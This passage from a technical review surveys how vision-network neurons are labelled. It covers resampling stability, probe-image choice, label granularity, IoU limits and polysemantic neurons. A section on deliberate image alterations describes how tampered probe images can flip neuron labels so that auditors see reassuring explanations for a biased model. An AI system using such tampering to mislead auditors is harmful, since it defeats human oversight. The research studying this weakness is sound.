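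Yan and colleagues also derive a limit on how far a measured score can be from its true value, meaning the score on an unlimited supply of images from the same source. For IoU, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every concept at once:

|measured IoU − true IoU| ≤ √( ln(2m / δ) / 2n )

Here m is the number of concepts in the vocabulary, and n is the number of probe images in which the neuron fires or the concept is present. This version scores whole images, not pixels. With Broden's 1,197 concepts and δ = 0.05, keeping every error below 0.01 requires an n of about 54,000, most of Broden's 63,305 images. The limit is for the worst case, so typical errors are smaller, but it shows why a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 over the next label deserves little trust.

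Some scores are especially hard to estimate for rare concepts. Yan and colleagues simulated a concept that appears in one image in a thousand. A probe dataset of 10,000 images would contain about ten examples of it, and any estimate of P(firing | concept) would rest on those ten. IoU was less affected because it also counts the many images on which the neuron fires without the concept.

The candidate sets are also guaranteed to include the right label with high probability, provided that the right concept is in the vocabulary, its true score exceeds every other concept's by a clear margin, and the probe images are drawn independently from the source of interest. Under these conditions, each resample has a high probability of producing the right label. The set leaves out the right label only if that label comes first in five or fewer of the 100 resamples, which is very unlikely.

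The proof treats the 100 resamples as independent datasets, but they all reuse the same images. If the original collection is unrepresentative, all 100 can be wrong together. The proof's assumption about the vocabulary also rules out the missing-concept problem.

Yan and colleagues applied the method to three image classifiers: ResNet-50, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt-Base, and ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a series of patches.

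| Network | Labelling method | Average share of resamples with the most frequent label | Average number of labels needed to cover 90% of resamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Network Dissection | 79.2% | 2.08 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | Network Dissection | 91.3% | 1.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Dissect | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Network Dissection | 27.8% | 6.99 |
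| ConvNeXt-Base | CLIP-Dissect | 53.7% | 5.61 |

On ConvNeXt-Base, the labels from a single run of Network Dissection often change with a slightly different draw of images. On ResNet-50 its labels are fairly stable, more so than those of CLIP-Dissect. Stability doesn't make them more accurate, because the same nearest name can come first every time and still be wrong. In the earlier test on output neurons with known answers, CLIP-Dissect gave the right name more often than Network Dissection.

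### Small changes to the images

Resampling changes which images are in the dataset but not the images themselves. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) instead kept the same images and annotations, added faint random noise to the pixels, and relabelled the neurons of a VGG-16 scene classifier. The concept vocabulary, how often each concept appeared, and the context it appeared in all stayed the same.

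Noise at a level of 0.02, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, changed about 6% of Network Dissection's labels in the last convolutional layer. Noise at 0.05, which is still hard to see, changed about 18%. The figures for MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues' method for writing free descriptions, were 29% and 42%. The two methods' figures are not strictly comparable, because Srivastava and colleagues had to choose a cut-off for when two descriptions differ in meaning. Network Dissection's labels were more robust in earlier layers, where noise at 0.02 changed about 1% of labels in the fourth block of layers and none in the third.

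Deliberate changes to the images had a much larger effect. For each image, Srivastava and colleagues calculated a slight alteration that lowers a neuron's activation on its current concept and raises it on another. They altered fewer than 10% of the images and limited the change in any pixel to 4 steps out of 255. This changed 96% of the labels they targeted in the last convolutional layer. With a limit of 6 steps, they could change 57% to a label of their choice. They changed one neuron's label from "bus" to "bed", with an IoU of 0.17, by altering 2,532 of Broden's images. Labels for objects, parts, scenes and materials were easier to change than labels for colours and textures.

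None of these tests changed the network. An auditor who relies on probe images from a developer could therefore get reassuring labels for a biased model, and inspecting the images would probably not reveal the tampering.

### What one dataset cannot reveal

Every resample of ADE20K has roughly the same frequencies and contexts as ADE20K itself. Neuron 239's label could therefore look stable within each dataset, even if it was "pool table" in all 100 resamples of ADE20K and "horse" in all 100 resamples of Pascal.

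A study of language models shows how large this gap can be, although it concerns how neurons are selected, not how they are labelled. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) looked for a few neurons in Gemma 3 4B that predict whether its answer to a question will be false. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was between 0.45 and 0.69 when they resampled one set of questions, but between 0 and 0.29 when they switched to a different set.

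The biomedical questions gave the most stable selection of neurons under resampling, but that selection shared no neurons with the one from general web questions. Each selection contained only four to ten neurons, and most of these were strongly correlated with neurons the procedure did not select. Some of the differences between selections may therefore be swaps between nearly equivalent neurons.

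Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a similar problem when people interpret neurons by reading examples. BERT is a language model that turns a sentence into a list of activations. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 in its final layer were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described events such as the Battle of Britain. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a pocket or bag. Someone who had seen only one of these sets could have confidently given the neuron the wrong label.

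Bolukbasi and colleagues gave annotators groups of ten sentences from four text collections without telling them how each group had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the groups that most activated a single neuron, compared with 14% of random groups. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the collections. Random mixtures of neurons produced patterns about as often as single neurons (82%), so a clear pattern among the top examples is weak evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own.

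Part of the explanation is that BERT places sentences on similar subjects close together. The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours, so they share a subject even if the direction doesn't represent it. The collections also occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations from pairs of collections, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, all ten top sentences from one collection had lower activations than all ten from the other.

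Another test used word frequencies instead of relying on people to spot themes. The sentences in each collection were sorted into five groups by a neuron's activation, to check whether the frequency of a given word consistently rose or consistently fell from the lowest group to the highest. It did for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four. Because 1.9% is still far more than chance would produce, some neurons do have consistent associations, but most associations found in one collection did not hold across all four.

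### Should probe images resemble the training data?

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images similar to the network's training images. The earlier CLIP-Dissect results support this, because the method named an ImageNet classifier's output neurons far more accurately with ImageNet images than with Broden's. Oikarinen and Weng also combined the two collections and got 95.4%, about the same as with ImageNet alone, so adding less similar images did no harm. CLIP-Dissect uses only the 100 images that activate a neuron most, and for these neurons they probably came mostly from ImageNet. Adding images may do harm in Network Dissection, because it would change the threshold and pixel counts.

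Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest a way to check how similar a probe dataset is to the training data. They replace the classifier's final layer with one trained on the probe images, using the original network's predictions as the correct answers. The new layer has all the neurons it needs, so its errors reflect how poorly the probe images represent the original task. The new layer matched the original predictions 75.7% of the time with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal. The figure was 89.3% for a bird-recognition network whose probe and training images came from the same collection.

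By this measure, ADE20K is the better choice for the network trained on places, and neuron 239 should be called "pool table", even though "horse" has the higher score. That label is a reasonable description of how the neuron behaves on pictures like the training images. But if someone later uses the network on photographs of farms, the neuron may fire on horses, which a user relying on the label would not expect. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that such explanations apply only to images like the probe images.

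Images that resemble the training data also contain the same coincidences. Yan and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a chest X-ray model with a neuron that seems to represent cloudy areas in the lung but responds to markings specific to one hospital. If the cloudy scans in the training data usually carry these markings, more scans from that hospital will confirm the wrong label. Scans from a hospital that doesn't use the markings could show that the label is wrong.

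The choice of images should therefore depend on the question. Images like the training data are suited to finding out what a neuron responded to while the network was learning, and images from the setting where the network will be used are suited to finding out what it will respond to there. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets, which can at least show where a label stops applying. This has been difficult for vision networks because there are few annotated image collections, but machine-made masks like those La Rosa and Gilpin use could extend the test to unannotated images.

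## Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Annotation granularity is how specific a dataset's labels are and how finely they divide an image into regions. For example, dogs may all be labelled "dog" or be labelled by breed, and a label may apply to an outlined region, such as a dog's legs, or to the whole photograph.

In the cases below, the vocabulary contains a relevant name, but the name covers too much or too little. For example, a neuron that responds to many kinds of sports field is labelled "bullring". This differs from the case of the neuron described earlier, which got the names of unrelated objects because Broden has no name close to "vertical rails".

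The IoU does not distinguish these two errors, because it does not show which of its two shares is low. Suppose that a neuron fires on 50 of 10,000 pixels and receives one of two labels:

| | Label too narrow | Label too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels showing the concept | 10 | 250 |
| Pixels in both masks | 9 | 45 |
| Share of the firing that falls on the concept | 18% | 90% |
| Share of the concept on which the neuron fires | 90% | 18% |
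| IoU | 9 / 51 = 0.18 | 45 / 255 = 0.18 |

When a label is too narrow, the neuron also fires on many things outside the concept, so P(concept | firing) is low. A label that is too broad has a low P(firing | concept), because the neuron doesn't fire on most of what the label covers.

### What Broden's choices rule out

When Bau and colleagues merged several datasets into Broden, they had to choose one level of specificity for the labels. Each of their choices left something that the labels can't describe.

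| Choice | What a label cannot express | Can existing masks supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Merging synonyms | differences between things filed under one word | rarely |
| Ignoring "left", "top" and similar words | position, as in "left leg" | no |
| Leaving out 29 general words | broad kinds, such as "machine" | yes, by joining narrower masks |
| Naming scenes for whole images | which part of the scene matters | partly, through objects marked in the same image |
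| Naming textures for whole images | which object has the texture | no, because the texture photographs have no object labels |

The last column matters because researchers can join masks but cannot split them. A neuron that fires on every left leg and nothing else would get the label "leg" with an IoU of about 0.5, and no combination of Broden's names could raise that score. Scenes are easier to narrow down. For example, four neurons in the network that Mu and Andreas studied got the label "pillow OR (bed AND bedroom)", which describes one region of a bedroom.

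Broden+ was built to train segmentation networks. *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* explains that more than 400 scene names were mapped to 365, and *Concept Embedding Analysis* reports that very similar concepts were also merged and colours removed. These changes suit the dataset's purpose, but they can give a neuron a broader label.

### From bullrings to sports fields

Network Dissection gives neuron 106 in Mu and Andreas's ResNet-18 the label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. When Mu and Andreas allowed formulas of up to three concept names, the IoU rose to 0.12, and with up to ten it reached 0.17. The longest formula includes bullrings, pitches, baseball fields and stadiums, batter's boxes, and courts for volleyball, tennis and badminton, and excludes football fields and railings. Mu and Andreas conclude that the neuron detects sports fields in general, except football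 fields.

The arithmetic of IoU explains why the formula grows, and how much the exclusion means. Suppose that a label has a score of S, and that adding another name would bring in new pixels. The neuron fires on g of these pixels and is silent on h. The g pixels join the intersection, and they were already in the union because the neuron fires on them. The h pixels join only the union. The score therefore rises if

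g / h > S

or, put differently, if the neuron fires on more than S / (1 + S) of the added pixels. At a score of 0.05 that is about 5%, and at 0.17 it is about 15%. Excluding a name follows the same rule in reverse: the score rises if the neuron fires on less than that share of the removed pixels.

"NOT football field" is therefore evidence only that the neuron responds less to football fields than to other sports fields. The neuron fires on 0.5% of all pixels. Even if it fired on 10% of the football-field pixels that the rest of the formula covers, twenty times its average rate, leaving them out could raise the score. The formula is, however, good evidence that the label "bullring" is too narrow.

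Labels that are too narrow seem to be common. Of the 128 neurons that Mu and Andreas sampled and inspected, 50 had formulas that joined related names, such as several kinds of tower. For one neuron, changing the label from "vineyard" to "vineyard OR orchard OR corn field" raised the IoU from 0.057 to 0.127. Only 10 neurons had the opposite pattern, a name with an exception. Broden probably contributes to this imbalance, because it leaves out general words and offers few ways to divide a concept, so a neuron selective for left legs, for example, could not have been among the 10.

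Single-concept labels also make neurons look more alike than they are. Across the layer's 512 neurons, each single-concept label used belonged to 2.61 neurons on average, and 15 neurons were called "pool table". When labels were formulas combining three concepts, 97% of them belonged to a single neuron. Some of that variety is artificial, since so many formulas are possible that two nearly identical neurons can easily get different ones.

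### Water that is not blue, and plants in pots

Neuron 483 in the same network has the opposite problem. Its best formula is "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", so the label "water" alone would be too broad. Mu and Andreas could find this exception only because Broden has a colour name for every pixel. The same search could not have found it with Broden+, which has no colour annotations.

A further test suggests that the colour matters to the network. A neuron that responds to non-blue water is among the top contributors to the class "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas made the water in a swimming-hole picture blue, the prediction changed to "grotto", and several other networks made the same switch. This fits the formula, but recolouring the water probably affects many neurons, so the test does not isolate this neuron's effect.

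It can be harder to tell whether a label is too broad or too narrow when two datasets disagree. Ramaswamy and colleagues found two neurons with the label "plant" on ADE20K and "potted plant" on Pascal:

| Neuron | IoU for "plant" (ADE20K) | IoU for "potted plant" (Pascal) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.082 | 0.194 |
| 181 | 0.068 | 0.140 |

These neurons may respond only to plants in pots, which would make "plant" too broad, or to plants of all kinds, which would make "potted plant" too narrow. The higher scores on Pascal do not show which label is right, because scores from different datasets are not directly comparable. Researchers could test this by using one fixed threshold to compare how often each neuron fires on potted plants and on plants in the ground.

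### How size limits the score

The size ceiling on IoU, mentioned earlier, arises because the intersection of two masks cannot be larger than the smaller mask, and their union cannot be smaller than the larger one. If the neuron fires on a share f of all pixels and the concept covers a share s, then

IoU ≤ min(f, s) / max(f, s)

Network Dissection fixes f at 0.5%, which leaves only the size of the concept to set the limit:

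| Share of pixels showing the concept | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 |
| 0.02% | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 0.20 |
| 0.5% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.10 |
| 12.5% | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.025 |

A concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, or less than 0.02%, cannot pass the cut-off of 0.04. The method favours concepts about as large as the firing mask, regardless of what the neuron responds to.

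Colours are close to the upper limit on size. Broden's eleven colours together cover every pixel, so the average colour covers 9.1% of pixels and cannot score above 0.055. A neuron can pass 0.04 for a colour of that size only if at least 74% of its firing falls on that colour. A neuron with 70% would fail, although that is nearly eight times the share expected by chance.

One of Mu and Andreas's neurons may show this effect. They describe it as responding to red things, and its one-word label is "red", with an IoU of 0.045. When the search could use three names, it replaced "red" with places such as fire stations and bullrings, and the IoU rose to 0.058. "Red" still looks like the better description, but its mask probably includes many red pixels where the neuron does not activate.

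The average scene in Broden, by contrast, has 38 images, or 0.06% of the dataset's 63,305 images. The neuron fires on 0.5% of all pixels, an area equal to about 317 images, so its IoU with a scene of average size could not exceed 38 / 317, or 0.12.

That figure needs correcting because Network Dissection calculates each score only over images that have a label of the same category. If every scene-labelled image has one scene name, there are about 468 × 38, or 17,800, of them. A neuron that fires on 0.5% of their pixels covers the area of 89 images, which raises the limit to 38 / 89, or 0.43. If the neuron fires only within scene-labelled images, the limit stays at 0.12. The table's limits for scenes therefore depend on the neuron's firing rate on scene-labelled images, while those for colours need no correction because every image has colour labels.

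In practice, a scene neuron is unlikely to get near the limit, because the scene's mask covers the entire picture. Suppose the neuron covering 89 image areas fires on a quarter of each of the 38 bedroom pictures, perhaps on the beds. Its IoU for "bedroom" would be 9.5 / 117.5, or 0.08, even though it fires in every bedroom.

Size probably does not fully explain the earlier finding that looser firing thresholds produce more colour labels. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), equally wide bands of high and low activations also produced different mixtures of labels.

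### Choosing a level with WordNet

Some methods add broader names automatically using WordNet, a database of English words that records which things are kinds of other things. For example, it lists "dog" under "canine", "carnivore" and "animal".

Massidda and Bacciu, in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, matched Broden's object names to WordNet. To make a mask for a broader concept such as "animal", they combined the masks of everything beneath it, including dogs and cats. By their count, this turned 672 object names into 1,177 concepts without new annotation. In AlexNet, more than half of the distinct concepts that passed their IoU threshold had been added this way. One neuron can pass the threshold for both "house" and "building", so this result doesn't show that broader names described most neurons better.

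How specific the chosen label is depends on the score. For neuron 196 in the last block of a ResNet-18, Massidda and Bacciu list the five best concepts under each of two scores. The best concept by IoU is "house" (0.098), well ahead of "shelter" (0.035) and "building" (0.031). The best by P(firing | concept) is "bandstand" (0.631), followed by "pavilion" and "shed".

"Bandstand" comes first because P(firing | concept) always favours narrow names. If a broad concept consists of narrower ones that do not overlap, then

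P(firing | broad concept) = Σ wᵢ P(firing | narrower concept i)

where wᵢ is the share of the broad concept's pixels that belong to narrower concept i. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the broad name never beats the best of the narrower ones. P(concept | firing) has the opposite bias. Moving to a broader name can only add to the firing it covers, so this score cannot detect a label that is too general.

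"Bandstand" is a poor summary of what neuron 196 responds to. The label is not among the neuron's five best concepts by IoU, so its IoU is at most 0.021. Since P(firing | concept) is 0.631, at most about 2% of the neuron's firing is on bandstands. IoU balances the share of the concept's pixels on which the neuron fires against the share of the neuron's firing that falls on the concept. By the rule derived above, "building" would have a higher IoU than "house" only if the neuron fired on more than about 9% of the pixels that show buildings other than houses.

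*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVERT, a method that lets the user set how broad the labels are. It needs only names for whole images. The paper uses 50,000 ImageNet pictures with 1,000 class names and adds 473 broader names from WordNet. INVERT uses the AUC as its score, which is the probability that a random image of the concept activates the neuron more than a random image of anything else. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance level.

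The AUC doesn't have IoU's size limit, but it favours narrow labels. In four networks, Bykov and colleagues found that neurons generally reached their highest AUC for a single class. This is expected because the AUC of a broad concept is close to the average for its members, as long as the concept covers a small part of the dataset. INVERT therefore includes a setting, α, for the smallest share of images that a label may cover. Each class makes up 0.1% of the images, so setting α to 1% requires a label to cover at least ten classes.

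For neuron 88 in a ResNet-18, raising α produced three different labels:

| Label | Images covered | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
| recreational vehicle OR truck, but NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| public transport OR motor vehicle, but NOT car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

Bykov and colleagues call this a trade-off between simplicity and precision. The user decides where to stop and can see from the data what is lost at each step. INVERT's labels can also differ greatly from those chosen by IoU. In the last block of a ResNet-18 trained on places, the single-concept labels with the best AUC had an average IoU of 0.006, compared with 0.058 for Network Dissection's labels.

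*HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) avoids choosing a single level of generality for each neuron. For each concept in a WordNet hierarchy, the method trains a small classifier on a layer's activations and estimates how much each neuron contributes to that classifier. Neuron 445 in a VGG-19 contributed more than any other neuron to the classifiers for "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and also contributed to the one for "canine". These results are not independent, because a picture of a dog counts as an example of all five concepts. More than a hundred of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so a neuron that responded mainly to dogs could also help to recognise mammals.

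### Is there one correct level?

Labels at several levels of generality can truthfully describe the same neuron's responses. Neuron 106, for example, fires on both bullrings and sports fields. A label's quality depends on what a reader would infer from it. "Bullring" suggests that the neuron does not respond to tennis courts, while "sports field" suggests that it responds equally to all sports fields.

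The data can rule out some levels of the concept hierarchy. For example, naming just one kind of sports field is misleading if a neuron fires about equally often on every kind, but so is the general name if the neuron fires on one kind far more than on the rest. For some neurons, this comparison would point to a single level.

For other neurons, no level of the WordNet hierarchy fits. WordNet groups things by what they are, whereas a neuron in a vision network may group them by how they look. The labels for neuron 88 include recreational vehicles, large trucks and public transport but exclude pickups and cars, so the neuron may respond to large, box-shaped vehicles. WordNet has no such category, and the exceptions in the formulas are a sign of this mismatch.

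The best level also depends on what the label is for. "Sports field" is enough for someone surveying all 512 neurons in a layer, but someone investigating why the network misclassifies football fields needs to know that neuron 106 responds less to them. A list of how often the neuron fires on each kind of field would help both, and researchers could calculate it from the same masks.

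## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

A polysemantic neuron responds to two or more unrelated things. A broader name, such as "sports field", can often fix a label that is too narrow. But no useful name covers both cats and cars, so a neuron that responds to both needs at least two labels. Network Dissection gives each neuron only one.

### Telling polysemantic neurons from similar cases

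A neuron that responds to varied pictures may still represent a single concept. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to dog heads facing in any direction. Earlier layers detect left-facing and right-facing heads separately, and this neuron combines the two. Olah and colleagues call such a neuron "multifaceted" because it responds to several cases, but "dog head" covers them all. The vertical-rails neuron described earlier is similar, but its concept was missing from Broden.

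A neuron can also respond to several related concepts, such as vineyards, orchards and corn fields. Whether these count as one concept or three depends on how specific the label needs to be.

Some odd responses are only noise. A neuron that detects trains might occasionally fire on a fence or a staircase, but these errors would have no common theme, and a new set of images would produce different ones. A polysemantic neuron keeps responding to the same unrelated things across different sets of images.

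The best-known example is neuron 55 in InceptionV1's layer 4e, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. To look for a common feature, researchers generated images from scratch that activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The images contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues conclude that the neuron does not respond to "some subtle shared feature". The slight resemblance between car fronts and faces, with headlights as eyes, would not explain why the neuron also responds to legs.

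Such neurons also make it harder to trace how a network works. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. Olah and colleagues explain polysemantic neurons by what they call superposition, in which a network spreads one feature over several neurons that mainly do something else. In InceptionV1, they found a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car feature fed into several neurons that mostly detected dogs, rather than into a dedicated car neuron. They suggest that this saves neurons, and that later layers can still distinguish dogs from cars as long as the two rarely appear together.

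It isn't always obvious whether the things a neuron responds to are unrelated. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) examines the 50 inputs that most activate each of several neurons in models that process images and text. One neuron responded only to lamps, and another responded to people in some images and to brackets in others. It also classifies a neuron that responds to doughnuts and carrots as polysemantic, though someone else might call it a food neuron.

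### What a single label loses

Suppose that a neuron fires on every pixel showing any of k concepts and on nothing else. The concepts don't overlap, and each covers the same area A. The neuron's firing mask then has an area of kA, and for any one of the concepts

IoU = A / kA = 1 / k

A perfect detector of two things therefore scores 0.5 for each of them, and a perfect detector of five things scores 0.2.

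If the areas differ, each concept's IoU equals its share of the firing, and the most common concept in the probe images becomes the label. For example, if a neuron fires on 50 pixels, of which 20 show cat faces, 18 show car fronts and 12 show cat legs, the IoUs are 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24. The label "cat face" leaves out 60% of the firing, and it would change to "car front" if the probe dataset had slightly more cars.

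It might seem that the lower score would at least give a warning. It does so only for neurons that detect their concepts well. If the neuron fires on a share r of each concept's pixels, and the areas are again equal, then

IoU = r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

| Share of each concept on which the neuron fires | 1 concept | 2 concepts | 3 concepts | 5 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
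| 20% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.045 | 0.042 |

In the bottom row, a neuron that responds to five unrelated things scores almost as high as a neuron that responds to one. Many real scores are in this range. Single-concept labels averaged 0.059 in the ResNet-18 that Mu and Andreas studied. P(concept | firing) would distinguish the two neurons, because it falls from 1 for one concept to 0.2 for five.

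### Searching for a formula

A label that joins the concepts with OR avoids the 1/k limit. In the first example above, the formula "cat face OR car front OR cat leg" would have an IoU of 1. Mu and Andreas look for such formulas automatically. OR joins two masks, AND keeps only the pixels where they overlap, and AND NOT removes one mask from the other. The search has four steps:

1. Calculate the IoU of every single concept, as Network Dissection does, and keep the ten best.
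2. Extend each of these ten with every concept in the vocabulary, using OR, AND and AND NOT.
3. Calculate the IoU of all the new formulas and keep the ten best.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the formulas reach a chosen length, then return the one with the highest IoU.

This is a beam search, which follows a few promising candidates and drops the rest. Checking every formula would be impractical, because some 1,200 names and three ways of connecting them give about 15 billion formulas of up to three names.

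Allowing up to ten names per neuron raised the mean IoU in the ResNet-18 from 0.059 to 0.099. Mu and Andreas stopped at ten because longer formulas brought little further improvement. These are some of the results:

| Neuron | Best single name | IoU | Best formula of up to three names | IoU | IoU with up to ten names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | auditorium | 0.094 | auditorium OR indoor cinema OR theatre | 0.177 | 0.230 |
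| 12 | dining room | 0.042 | (dining room AND table) OR fire escape | 0.072 | 0.085 |
| 16 | ice rink | 0.031 | ice rink OR basketball court OR martial arts gym | 0.064 | 0.112 |
| 21 | bookcase | 0.063 | bookcase OR fire station OR book | 0.098 | 0.116 |
| 24 | fireplace | 0.053 | fireplace OR buffet OR pulpit | 0.058 | 0.060 |

Mu and Andreas judged that neuron 3 detects screens and that the other four neurons are polysemantic. They could not have determined this from the scores alone, because IoU more than doubles for both neuron 3 and neuron 16 as their formulas grow. Both formulas cover several things, and a person has to decide whether those things belong together.

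They made this decision for the 128 sampled neurons described earlier. They judged that 88 (69%) had a meaningful combination of concepts and counted the other 40 (31%) as polysemantic, meaning that these neurons fired for at least some unrelated concepts. Sampling error alone means that the polysemantic share of the whole layer could be anywhere from about 24% to 38%.

The readers' judgement probably matters more. The 88 include the 28 neurons whose formulas join apparently unrelated words for things that share a visual property. A reader who missed those properties would have counted 68 polysemantic neurons, or 53%. The readers may also have missed such properties themselves. Neuron 21's longest formula adds video shops, garage doors and convenience stores to the bookcases and fire stations. Full shelves and panelled doors both consist of repeated parallel lines, so the neuron may respond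 to a pattern that Broden has no label for.

### Do the extra names mean anything?

Longer formulas would score higher even if the extra names gave no information about the neuron. The formulas of up to ten names include every formula of one name, so the best score can't fall as the limit increases. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) note in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* that with no limit on length, the highest possible IoU would approach 1. Mu and Andreas report that the rise in mean IoU is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the extra names are informative, because some increase was guaranteed.

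The threshold for adding a name is also low. By the rule derived earlier, a new name raises a score of 0.059 if the neuron fires on more than about 6% of the pixels the name adds, and a score of 0.099 if it fires on more than 9%. If a scene has only ten images and the neuron happens to fire across the whole of one, it fires on 10% of the scene's pixels, which is enough in both cases. A concept this small would barely change the score, so the search would choose it only if no remaining name raised the score more.

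Padding of this kind can inflate the count of polysemantic neurons by making a neuron that responds to one thing look as if it responds to several. This may be true of neuron 24, whose ten-name formula adds buffets, pulpits and microwaves to "fireplace" and excludes five other things, but raises the score only from 0.053 to 0.060. Mu and Andreas describe the neuron as responding to "beds/fireplaces/other", but beds are not in the formula, so they must have relied partly on the pictures. Neuron 16 is stronger evidence of polysemanticity, since its score more than triples.

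Reporting each name's contribution would help separate these cases. Suppose two neurons both receive the formula "fireplace OR pulpit". If 45% of the first neuron's firing falls on fireplaces and 40% on pulpits, its label needs both names. If the second neuron's figures are 80% and 3%, "pulpit" is probably unnecessary. Choosing the formula on half the images and scoring it on the other half would also show how much of the improvement comes from coincidence.

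### Formulas that beam search misses

Beam search can also return the wrong formula. It cannot go back to a candidate that it has dropped, even if that candidate would have led to a better result two steps later. La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU, up to a given length. They start by rewriting the score:

IoU = H / (F + E)

H is the number of pixels in both the formula's mask and the firing mask, F is the number of pixels on which the neuron fires, and E is the number of pixels in the formula's mask on which the neuron is silent. Only H and E depend on the formula. If no pixel has more than one annotation, H for two names joined with OR is the sum of their separate H values, and E is the sum of their separate E values. When annotations overlap, the search has to compare the masks to get exact values, but it can calculate upper and lower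 limits without comparing them.

These limits show how high a partial formula could score once more names are added. If that score is below one that another formula is certain to reach, the search drops the partial formula and every formula built from it. The upper limits are never too low, so the search cannot drop the best formula.

On Broden, where annotations often overlap, the exact search took about 96 minutes per neuron for formulas of up to three names, and an ordinary beam search took 99 minutes. When La Rosa and Gilpin compared the two searches in three convolutional networks trained on places, beam search missed the optimal formula for 9% of neurons in a ResNet-18, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet-161. Their beam searches kept five formulas at each step, so the original version, which kept ten, may have missed somewhat fewer.

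For the affected ResNet-18 neurons, the mean IoU was only slightly lower with beam search (0.073) than with exact search (0.077). Still, most of the differing formulas contained different concepts, so a reader could get a different idea of what the neuron responds to. Beam search described one neuron as "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036. The optimal formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", with an IoU of 0.040, which doesn't require the sinks to be white.

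Some formulas differ in meaning but have the same score. One neuron received the label "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that it doesn't respond to ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset contains no ball pits in dining rooms, so it provides no evidence for this. Exact search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which applies the exception only to flowers. Both formulas pick out the same pixels in the dataset, so a search can't distinguish them without new images.

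Even an exact search covers only formulas built by adding one name at a time. These can express "(cat AND leg) OR car", but not "(cat AND leg) OR (car AND wheel)", because the last step would have to add two names at once. A neuron that responds to two unrelated things may well respond to a specific part or variety of each, as the cat and car neuron does, and such a formula cannot always describe both.

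### Splitting one neuron into several

Another approach is to divide a neuron's responses into groups and describe each group separately. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) take the 100 images that activate a neuron most and compare them by the layer's activations. Similar images form clusters, and each cluster gives a direction in the layer's activations that should represent one concept. Neuron 35, for example, responded to apples and to sports, and three of its top images showed a net-like pattern. The method found two directions for this neuron, and the images that scored highest along each one resembled only one of the neuron's original concepts. Neuron 16's top images formed a single cluster.

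One weakness is that a layer's activations reflect everything in a picture. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, give the example of a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Two pictures can both show this but look very different to the rest of the layer because one also contains an aeroplane and the other a boat. Dreyer and colleagues therefore group images by what drives the neuron. For each neuron i in the layer below, they calculate

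Rᵢ = aᵢ × ∂a / ∂aᵢ

where aᵢ is the lower neuron's activation, a is the activation of the neuron they want to split, and ∂a / ∂aᵢ is how much a would change per unit of change in aᵢ.

Suppose a neuron responds to hairy dogs and to mazes, as in one of the paper's examples, and the layer below has one neuron for fur and one for straight lines. On a dog picture, the fur neuron has an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.5, and the line neuron is inactive, so their contributions are 2 and 0. On a maze picture, the fur neuron is inactive and the line neuron has an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.6, so the contributions are 0 and 1.8. Clustering these pairs separates dogs from mazes. Each cluster becomes a "virtual neuron", and a new picture is assigned to the cluster whose contributions are most similar to its own.

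Dreyer and colleagues tested this on three ResNets trained on ImageNet. One neuron's top images separated into lipsticks and boars, and another's into white spots on dark round objects and white spots on bird wings. They used CLIP to measure whether image regions within a cluster resembled each other more than regions from different clusters. By this measure, their method did better than clustering by activations. They acknowledge that CLIP's similarity scores may not match human judgments and that the method still needs human evaluation.

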